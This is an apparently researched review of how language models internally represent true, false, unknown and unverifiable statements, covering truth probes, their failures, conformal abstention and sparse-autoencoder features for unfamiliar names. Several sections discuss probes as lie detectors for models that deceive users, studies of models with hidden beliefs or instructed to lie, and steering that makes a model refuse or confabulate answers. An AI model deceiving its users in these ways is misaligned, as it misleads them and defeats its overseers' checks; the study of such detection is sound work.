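# How language models internally represent unknown, uncertain and non-factual statements

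## Truth probes and the statements they leave out

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. It learns many facts from the very large collections of text it is trained on, for instance that Riga is in Latvia. These facts are spread over billions of numerical settings, so nobody can simply look them up. Researchers have therefore built truth probes, which are small classifiers that take the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement and label the statement true or false. A probe with only those two labels is a binary probe.

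Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope of using them as lie detectors. If a model asserts something while its internal activations resemble those it produces for false statements, it may be deceiving its user. But models also write fiction, give opinions and write about people and places that never appeared in their training text. Whether a "false" reading means anything in these cases depends on how models represent statements that are not plainly true or false.

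### How a truth probe works

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. An activation is the list, or vector, that the model has computed for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

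Most researchers probe the last token of a statement, usually the full stop, because it is the only token whose activation can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested that choice on Meta's Llama 2 models. They asked a model to judge "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Copies had an effect at the city name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations at the end of the statement probably store its truth value, and trained their probes on those.

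Training a probe requires sentences with known labels. Marks and Tegmark filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" once correctly and once incorrectly for each city, so "The city of Riga is in Latvia" would be labeled true and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" false. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, because otherwise a final word such as "China" might have revealed the label. The researcher runs each sentence through the model, saves one activation from it, and then looks for a rule that separates the activations of true sentences from those of false ones.

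For a linear probe the rule is a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The probe labels a statement "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative. The vector w is called the truth direction because it is the direction in activation space along which the probe separates true statements from false ones. Researchers often pass the score through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, but that value is not necessarily a reliable probability.

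The simplest way to find w is the mean-difference recipe. One averages the activations of all true training sentences, averages those of all false ones, and subtracts:

w = (mean of true) − (mean of false)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 2) for false ones. Then w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts the zero point halfway between the averages. A new sentence with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. The logistic function turns this score into about 0.82, so the probe labels the sentence true.

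Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It chooses the w that best fits the labels, and Marks and Tegmark argue that it can tilt the direction away from truth to compensate for some unrelated feature of the sentences. They compared the two methods by pushing a model's activations along w while the model judged Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false sentences TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mean-difference direction from the city sentences scored 0.77. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, so a direction can classify well and still have little influence on the model's answers.

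A further worry is that a probe with thousands of adjustable weights might find a "truth direction" in any set of numbers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Four types of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model and 1.0 on the trained one, which shows that the separation between true and false statements comes from training.

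### Early findings and later qualifications

The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that are now several generations old. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters in the larger Llama 2 models, and that a direction often carried over between topics. For example, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of Spanish translations. Sentences with "not" were harder to classify, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. Once they included negated sentences, they needed two directions. A general direction points from false to true in every sentence, while a polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two and fails on negations.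 After separating the directions, Bürger and colleagues reported 94% accuracy, both on plain factual statements and on lies that models told in role-play scenarios.

Later researchers have narrowed these claims considerably. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer instead of one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for affirmative city sentences ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards, but the problem disappeared by the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied a layer in between, so Poulis and colleagues interpreted the two-dimensional subspace as a passing stage in the model's computation. They also found that probes for simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes also transfer better in more capable models. In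 Bao and colleagues' tests, probes failed to transfer from affirmative to negated sentences on all six topics in the smallest Llama 2 model and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

Probes are also sensitive to wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, inverted the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. The less a statement resembled ordinary training text, the worse probes separated true statements from false ones, even when trained afresh on the altered statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both broad and narrow truth directions in the same model. Their probes transferred well between several kinds of truth but performed close to chance on answers that a model had changed to please the user.

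*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tested eight earlier probes and described current lie detection probes as "far from reliable". In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The truth probe in the style of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger scored an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer above the correct one. Its training data had not included cases where truth and compliance conflicted.

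Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation of why language models might develop a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. If this explanation is right, the truth direction is a by-product of prediction, and a sentence that is neither true nor false need not have a clear value along it.

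### Two questions in one label

The early training sets deliberately excluded such sentences. Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that their models were very likely to understand, so they used only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries. They also used statements from CommonClaim, which human raters had labelled true, false or neither, but kept only those the raters had unanimously called true or false. Their definition of truth did not cover expressions of opinion such as "I like that plan". These choices were sensible for a first study of factual truth, but a probe trained this way has no examples of other kinds of statement.

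"Neither true nor false" also conflates whether the facts make a claim true or false with whether the model has support for it, meaning information from training that favours the claim or its negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a model has no basis for calling it false if the name Bissau never appeared in its training data. A researcher who trains a probe on that model with the label "false" is then recording a fact about geography rather than about the model.

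Their own definition concerns only the model. Write φ for a statement, ¬φ for its negation and K for what the model has retained from training. The statement then has one of three states:

- true, if the support for φ is high enough: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if the support for ¬φ is high enough: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both fall short: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

The thresholds ζ and ξ are numbers above 0 and up to 1. With both at 0.8, a statement with support of 0.9 is true for the model, and one with support of 0.05 both for and against it is neither true nor false. A statement with 0.5 both for and against it is also neither, so the definition gives conflicting evidence the same label as a lack of evidence. The definition is also hard to apply directly, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training text contained. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad work around this by using synthetic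 statements, which are fact-like sentences about invented names, to train a three-way probe whose third label is "neither".

The table below applies both questions to six kinds of statement. The last column gives a reasonable expectation rather than a measurement, because the answer varies from model to model.

| Kind of statement | Example | Does the world settle it? | Is the model likely to have support for it? |
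|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure real fact | "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors." | Yes; Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label it true from a drug database | Doubtful, especially in a small model |
| Invented town | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." | No, since neither place exists; some would call it false for that reason | No |
| Fictional city | "Gotham City is in New Jersey." | Not as a claim about the real New Jersey; Batman comics can settle it within the story | Yes, as a claim about the comics |
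| Opinion | "Lisbon is more beautiful than Madrid." | No | Some on both sides |
| Future event | "It will rain in Riga on 1 March 2040." | Not yet | Only general knowledge of the climate |
| Paradox | "This sentence is false." | No; calling it true makes it false, and the reverse | Not for either label, though many texts discuss the sentence |

Obscure facts cause the most confusion. The sentence about PR-104 is true, but the model may not know it. It therefore belongs under "true" in a list of facts, but under "neither" in a description of what the model has retained if the model doesn't know it. By contrast, the model has plenty of information about Gotham City, but statements about it can't be checked against the real world. A "neither" statement is one that an experiment labels neither true nor false, for any of the reasons in the table, so a result about invented towns may not hold for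 opinions.

### Lies and confabulations

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. This definition is hard to apply to language models because it is hard to establish what they believe. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to say otherwise, and they check it by sampling five answers to each question. Other researchers build beliefs into the model. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written-out reasoning, and found that activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were simply instructed to lie.

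A confabulation is a fluent answer that a model produces with neither knowledge to support it nor a belief that contradicts it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one, under identical instructions. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model consistently repeats because its training data contained them, and from lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward.

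A confabulating model has no belief that contradicts its answer, so a "false" score from a truth probe is not evidence that the model lied, even if the answer is wrong. Treating every "false" score as a sign of lying will misclassify guesses as deception.

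## How a true-or-false probe scores a statement that is neither

A binary probe returns a number for any activation, including those from jokes and unfinished sentences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate this with a mean-difference probe on Llama 3 8B. The probe confidently labelled words such as "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence, before the sentence had claimed anything. In another example, they added text after a false statement about a city. The probe scored the statement's full stop 0.39, which counts as false, and the question mark at the end of the added text 0.95.

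### What the score leaves out

The score depends only on how far an activation lies along the truth direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the probe had weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0. The score would then equal the first number, whatever the second was. If true training statements lie near (2, 0) and false ones near (−2, 0), the logistic function turns their scores into about 0.88 and 0.12.

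Suppose that statements about invented towns form a third cluster near (0.5, 3). The probe outputs 0.62 for them, so it labels them true with modest confidence. If the cluster were near (1.8, 3) instead, the output would be 0.86, almost the same as for a true statement. Yet both positions are at least three units from the centre of either training cluster, and no training example resembles them. An activation at (1.8, 300) would also get 0.86. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe's output likewise depends on only one direction, and the 4,095 directions at right angles to it have no effect.

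A binary probe also cannot give both "true" and "false" a low score, because its output for "false" is always one minus its output for "true". If a model has support of 0.05 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation, the closest the probe can come is 0.5 for each, which is also what it should return when the evidence is strong but evenly divided.

### What a middle score means

An output near 0.5 can mean that the model is unsure about the statement or that the probe is uninformative for that kind of input. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, the score alone does not distinguish these cases. It is therefore unreliable as a "neither" label. In the two-number example, activations at (0, 0) and (0, 3) both get 0.5. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between the true and false clusters, where one might expect a statement with mixed evidence. The point (0, 3) lies in a region without training examples,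 and the model may have clear information there that the probe does not measure.

The output also depends on the length of w. The mean-difference recipe would give w = (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0) in this example. Every label would stay the same, but the output for the cluster at (0.5, 3) would rise from 0.62 to 0.88. Researchers can correct for this by calibrating the probe, so that about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. But if they calibrate it only on true and false statements, they don't know what 0.7 means for a statement that is neither.

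Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, provide evidence that a probe can be uncertain when the model is not. They compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J. To query a model, they asked it a question and read off the probability of each possible answer. To probe it, they trained a linear classifier on its activation for a question paired with a proposed answer. In their illustration, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer a 0.1 chance of being correct.

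Earlier researchers had compared such disagreements to deception. Liu and colleagues instead divided them into three groups:

- confabulation, where the query gives a wrong answer and the probe is uncertain
- "deception", where the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right
- heterogeneity, where queries and probes are each more accurate on different sets of questions.

They kept the word "deception" for consistency with earlier papers and did not claim that the models intended to mislead anyone.

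The probes were more accurate than queries overall, but by very different margins. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and queries 61.8% on yes–no questions from web searches, 88.6% and 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. Probes and queries rarely gave confident but opposite answers on the first two datasets. They often did on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the web search questions.

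Of these findings, heterogeneity matters most for interpreting a middle score. On many questions the probe was uncertain while the model gave the correct answer a high probability. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's outputs was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. A middle score is thus weak evidence that a model lacks an answer. This also makes the confabulation category less secure, because it treats the probe's uncertainty as a sign that the model has no firm view. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment, so their proportions are unlikely to hold for current models, but the distinction between the three kinds of disagreement remains useful.

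### What the training labels leave open

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that training data cannot establish that a probe's high and low scores measure truth. Researchers need sentences whose labels nobody would dispute, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining sentences, many other properties coincide with truth. Their examples include being true and easy to verify online, being true and commonly believed, and being true or ambiguous.

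These differences matter when a probe scores a statement that is neither true nor false. Suppose two probes have correctly classified every undisputed sentence they were given. One has learned to detect "true or ambiguous", so it gives "France is hexagonal" a high score. The other has learned to detect "true and easy to verify online", so it gives the same sentence a low score. Both probes fit the training data equally well, and adding more undisputed facts that are easy to look up would not distinguish them, because both properties hold for all such facts.

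Levinstein and Herrmann also found that existing probes had learned something other than truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and applied it to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Depending on the layer, it classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations. After they added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%.

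They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and minimises the following quantity:

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises outputs near the middle. For the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a confident answer even if the model has no basis for one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, these probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the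 probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

A probe's probabilities can be accurate without being the model's own degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe is trained to extract useful information from activations, whatever role that information plays in the model.

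### Criteria for a belief, and the replies

The same two philosophers followed up with a proposal for what a better probe would have to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the probe's readings are mostly correct for statements on which the model should have true beliefs.
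- Coherence: the readings fit together logically across negations, combinations of sentences and rewordings.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation works for different subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on the representation in the way that a person's behaviour depends on beliefs.

Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. To test whether it uses a representation as a belief, a researcher could push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, this would be evidence that it had been using the representation that way.

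Coherence is particularly helpful for statements that are neither true nor false, because researchers can check it without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe's outputs for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. If a probe gave 0.86 both to "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and to its negation, it could not be measuring a coherent belief. But a probe could pass this test by giving "even" 0.9 and "odd" 0.1, even though a model has no grounds for preferring either. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a further calibration test on claims like the one about stars, where a good probe should presumably give scores near 0.5. Researchers would have to use that test alongside the others, because a probe that always returned 0.5 would pass it.

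The first replies addressed negation. Herrmann and Levinstein say their earlier results prompted Marks and Tegmark to look for representations that remain coherent across combinations of sentences. Bürger and colleagues also responded to the negation problem, finding a polarity-sensitive direction. These replies fix a specific failure, but they don't answer the argument about properties that coincide with truth. A negated sentence about a city is as easy to verify as an affirmative one, so adding negated sentences to the training data does not separate truth from verifiability.

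Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address "neither" statements more directly. They adopt versions of the accuracy, uniformity and use criteria and add one they call selectivity, which requires that a probe not label a statement true or false if it is neither. More recent results give little reason to think the original concerns are outdated. Von Klinski and colleagues still call for training data that separates truth from the concepts that usually accompany it. Cooney found that four lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie, but concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

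### Letting a binary probe abstain

A binary probe can meet the selectivity criterion only if it has some way to abstain. Conformal prediction is a common method for this. It leaves the trained probe unchanged and replaces its single label with a prediction set, which may contain "true", "false", both labels or neither of them. In the version that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use with binary probes, the procedure is in effect as follows:

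1. Set aside some labelled true and false statements that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. For each one, calculate exp(−y·s), where s is the probe's score before the logistic function and y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. This nonconformity score is high when the correct label fits the probe's score badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and use the calibration scores to set a threshold.
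4. For a new statement, calculate the nonconformity score for each label in turn, and keep the labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

Suppose a calibration set has five true statements, with probe scores of 2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.2, and four false ones, with scores of −2.4, −2.0, −1.8 and −1.5. The true statement at 1.2 fits worst, with a nonconformity score of exp(−1.2) = 0.30. With nine statements and an error rate of 10%, this largest nonconformity score is the threshold. If a new true or false statement comes from the same source as these nine, each of the ten is equally likely to fit worst. The nonconformity score of the new statement's correct label will therefore exceed the threshold at most one time in ten.

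A less accurate probe would have a higher threshold. Suppose it gave one of the true calibration statements a score of −0.4. That statement's nonconformity score would be exp(0.4) = 1.49, and this would become the threshold. The table shows the results of applying each threshold to three new statements.

| Probe score | Nonconformity of "true" | Nonconformity of "false" | Prediction set, threshold 0.30 | Prediction set, threshold 1.49 |
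|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.17 | 6.05 | true | true |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 | empty | true |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.22 | empty | true and false |

A set with one label is a confident prediction. A set with both labels means both are plausible, and an empty set means both fit badly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat empty and double sets as abstentions and label those statements "neither". With this formula, empty sets occur when there is a gap between the scores of true and false statements, and double sets occur when the scores overlap. A given probe can therefore produce empty sets or double sets, but not both.

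The accurate probe abstains on the cluster at (0.5, 3), whose score of 0.5 falls in the gap, but the less accurate probe still labels it true. Neither probe abstains on the cluster at (1.8, 3), because 1.8 is a normal score for a true statement. A stricter threshold would help little, because to exclude a score of 1.8, the accurate probe would also have to reject the correct labels of four of its nine calibration statements.

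The 90% guarantee does not apply here because it requires the new statement to come from the same source as the calibration set and one of the two labels to be correct. A "neither" statement does not meet either condition. The failure also occurred in a test on a real model, Llama 3 8B, where most statements about invented cities scored within the ranges for true or false. To catch the cluster at (1.8, 3), a researcher would also need to measure the second number, which the binary probe discards.

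### How a truth signal might arise

Whether statements about unknown things are grouped with true ones depends on how a model computes its truth signal. The toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues is simple enough to follow this computation step by step. Each training text has four tokens, a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute, for instance "Riga Latvia Tallinn Estonia". Every subject has one correct attribute. In some texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. There is some evidence that false statements also cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict.

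The model learns its associations in both directions. When it processes "Riga", it adds a vector for the stored attribute, Latvia, and subtracts one for Riga. When it processes "Latvia", it adds a vector for the matching subject, Riga, and subtracts one for Latvia. If all these vectors have the same strength, the contributions after "Riga Latvia" cancel:

(Latvia − Riga) + (Riga − Latvia) = 0

After the false pair "Riga Estonia" nothing cancels, because Estonia brings up Tallinn instead:

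(Latvia − Riga) + (Tallinn − Estonia)

If the vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the remainder is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one. The activation is therefore shorter when the recalled attribute matches the stated one.

The difference in length becomes a truth direction when the model normalises the activation, dividing it by its own length. Suppose the activation also contains a component of length 1 that is the same in every text, such as the vector marking the token's position. After normalisation, this component has a value of 1 for the true pair and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the false pair, so a linear probe can tell the two pairs apart. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe can separate the two cases at the attribute token. Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second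 attribute when the first was correct. In a slightly more realistic version with 512 subjects, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 training batches, while the truth signal took about 7,500 to appear.

Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, shows signs of similar behaviour. It gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. But Ravfogel and colleagues think real models are unlikely to use exactly this mechanism, and describe it as one possible route to a truth direction.

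Their account concerns subjects whose attributes the model has memorised. Applying it to a subject the model has stored nothing about is an inference, and the result depends on the rest of the statement. In the pair "Staakess Latvia", the invented town contributes nothing, while Latvia contributes Riga − Latvia. The remainder has a squared length of 2, so the constant component becomes 1/√3, or about 0.58, between the values for true and false. In "Staakess Marbate", neither name has associations, so the remainder is 0 and the constant component is 1, the same as for a true statement.

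In this simple case, the truth signal measures the absence of a mismatch between the recalled and stated attributes. A mismatch can be absent because the two agree or because the model has nothing to compare. The numbers are not predictions for Llama, since a real model would split an invented name into familiar fragments with their own associations. But the case illustrates how a model could develop a working truth direction that assigns no consistent value to statements about things it has never encountered.

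## How models detect unfamiliar names

A statement can lack support in a model because the name in it did not appear in the model's training data. Activations differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it cannot, and changing these activations can make a chat model answer a question or decline it. But a model can recognise a name and still be unable to recall the fact a question asks for, and this causes some of its wrong answers.

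### Splitting an activation into features

Much of this research relies on sparse autoencoders. A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a value for every feature:

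a = JumpReLU(x·W + b)

Here x is the activation, W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of constants. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d by its value and adds up the results, plus a constant vector c:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

There are more features than there are numbers in the activation, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises the following quantity, where λ sets the price of each active feature:

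loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose each activation had two numbers and the autoencoder had three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could represent the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Both are exact, but the second has a lower loss because it uses only one active feature.

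The autoencoder receives no labels during training, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature responds to by examining the text that activates it. With a truth probe, they choose the concept first and then look for a direction that fits it.

### Sorting names by what the model can answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models to search for features that respond to known or unknown names. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the Wikidata database and had the model complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

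These labels depend on the model's own answers, so a real but obscure film can be labeled unknown. They are also rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess an attribute correctly, or know a film well and still miss the details in the test.

The researchers then took the activation at the last token of each name and calculated a separation score for every feature:

separation score = (share of unknown entities on which the feature is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

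To find features that respond to unknown entities, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature on four types of entity. They took the share of unknown entities for which the feature was active and subtracted the share of known ones. A feature that is active for 70% of unknown players and 10% of known players scores 0.6 on players. For features that respond to known entities, they reversed the subtraction. They then chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types. If the feature above scores only 0.3 on songs, its minimum is at most 0.3. This ruled out features that respond only to basketball players, for example. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

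In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were concentrated in the middle layers. The selected known-entity feature is at layer 13. The selected unknown-entity feature is at layer 15 and is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered film title "20 Angry Men".

The two features only partly separate known from unknown names. Che and Li (2026) audited both in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using 800 entities held out from the original selection. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, with the following results.

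| Share of songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature stayed inactive on 47% of these songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, but an inactive feature is still only weak evidence that a model knows a name.

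Predictability alone does not explain these features, even though obscure names are hard to predict. If the features responded to any unlikely word, their values should track the probability the model had given each token. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text, and the largest correlation in any of the three models was 0.067.

### Turning recognition up and down

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

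new activation = x + αd

Researchers asked a model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them. When they added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's prompt, the model declined almost all of the questions, for all four types of entity. Adding the direction also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

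Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model confabulate. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the direction added it invented an answer. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature had similar effects, but the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

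The researchers steered strongly, setting α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. Without steering, the model said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born in Berlin. With α at 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 1,100 it produced a stray instruction about baseball. Che and Li repeated the experiment with a larger sample and α set to 400. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

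Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known Polish names from 24% to 100%, while steering the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

Part of the effect may come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model recalls a fact, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then carry attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B promote words such as "NBA" and "Raptors". Ferrando and colleagues found that such heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened this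 attention for known names, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it for unknown names.

Ten randomly chosen features served as a baseline for each change. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons in both Gemma models, and in seven of ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-entity feature did so in nine.

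These features affect the chat model's refusals even though the autoencoders learned them from the base model, which only continues text. Google added examples that encourage refusals later, when it fine-tuned the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made use of a recognition mechanism that the base model already had. Such a mechanism would help a base model predict text, because "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has an almost certain continuation, while the same sentence about a stranger could end with many sports. Fine-tuning then only has to link the absence of recognition to a refusal.

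### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described how such a link might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's computation. They used it to trace which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then checked the results by changing the features in the real model.

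One example concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the second answer as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
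2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups.
4. If nothing suppresses them, the "can't answer" features outweigh the features that push towards naming a sport, and the model declines.

On this account, an unfamiliar name leaves the default on, so the model does not have to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

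The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive for Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The circuit can also misfire. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the model eventually declined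 to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, none of the known-answer features was active and the model declined without intervention.

These are selected case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal values. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

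### Testing the features at normal strength

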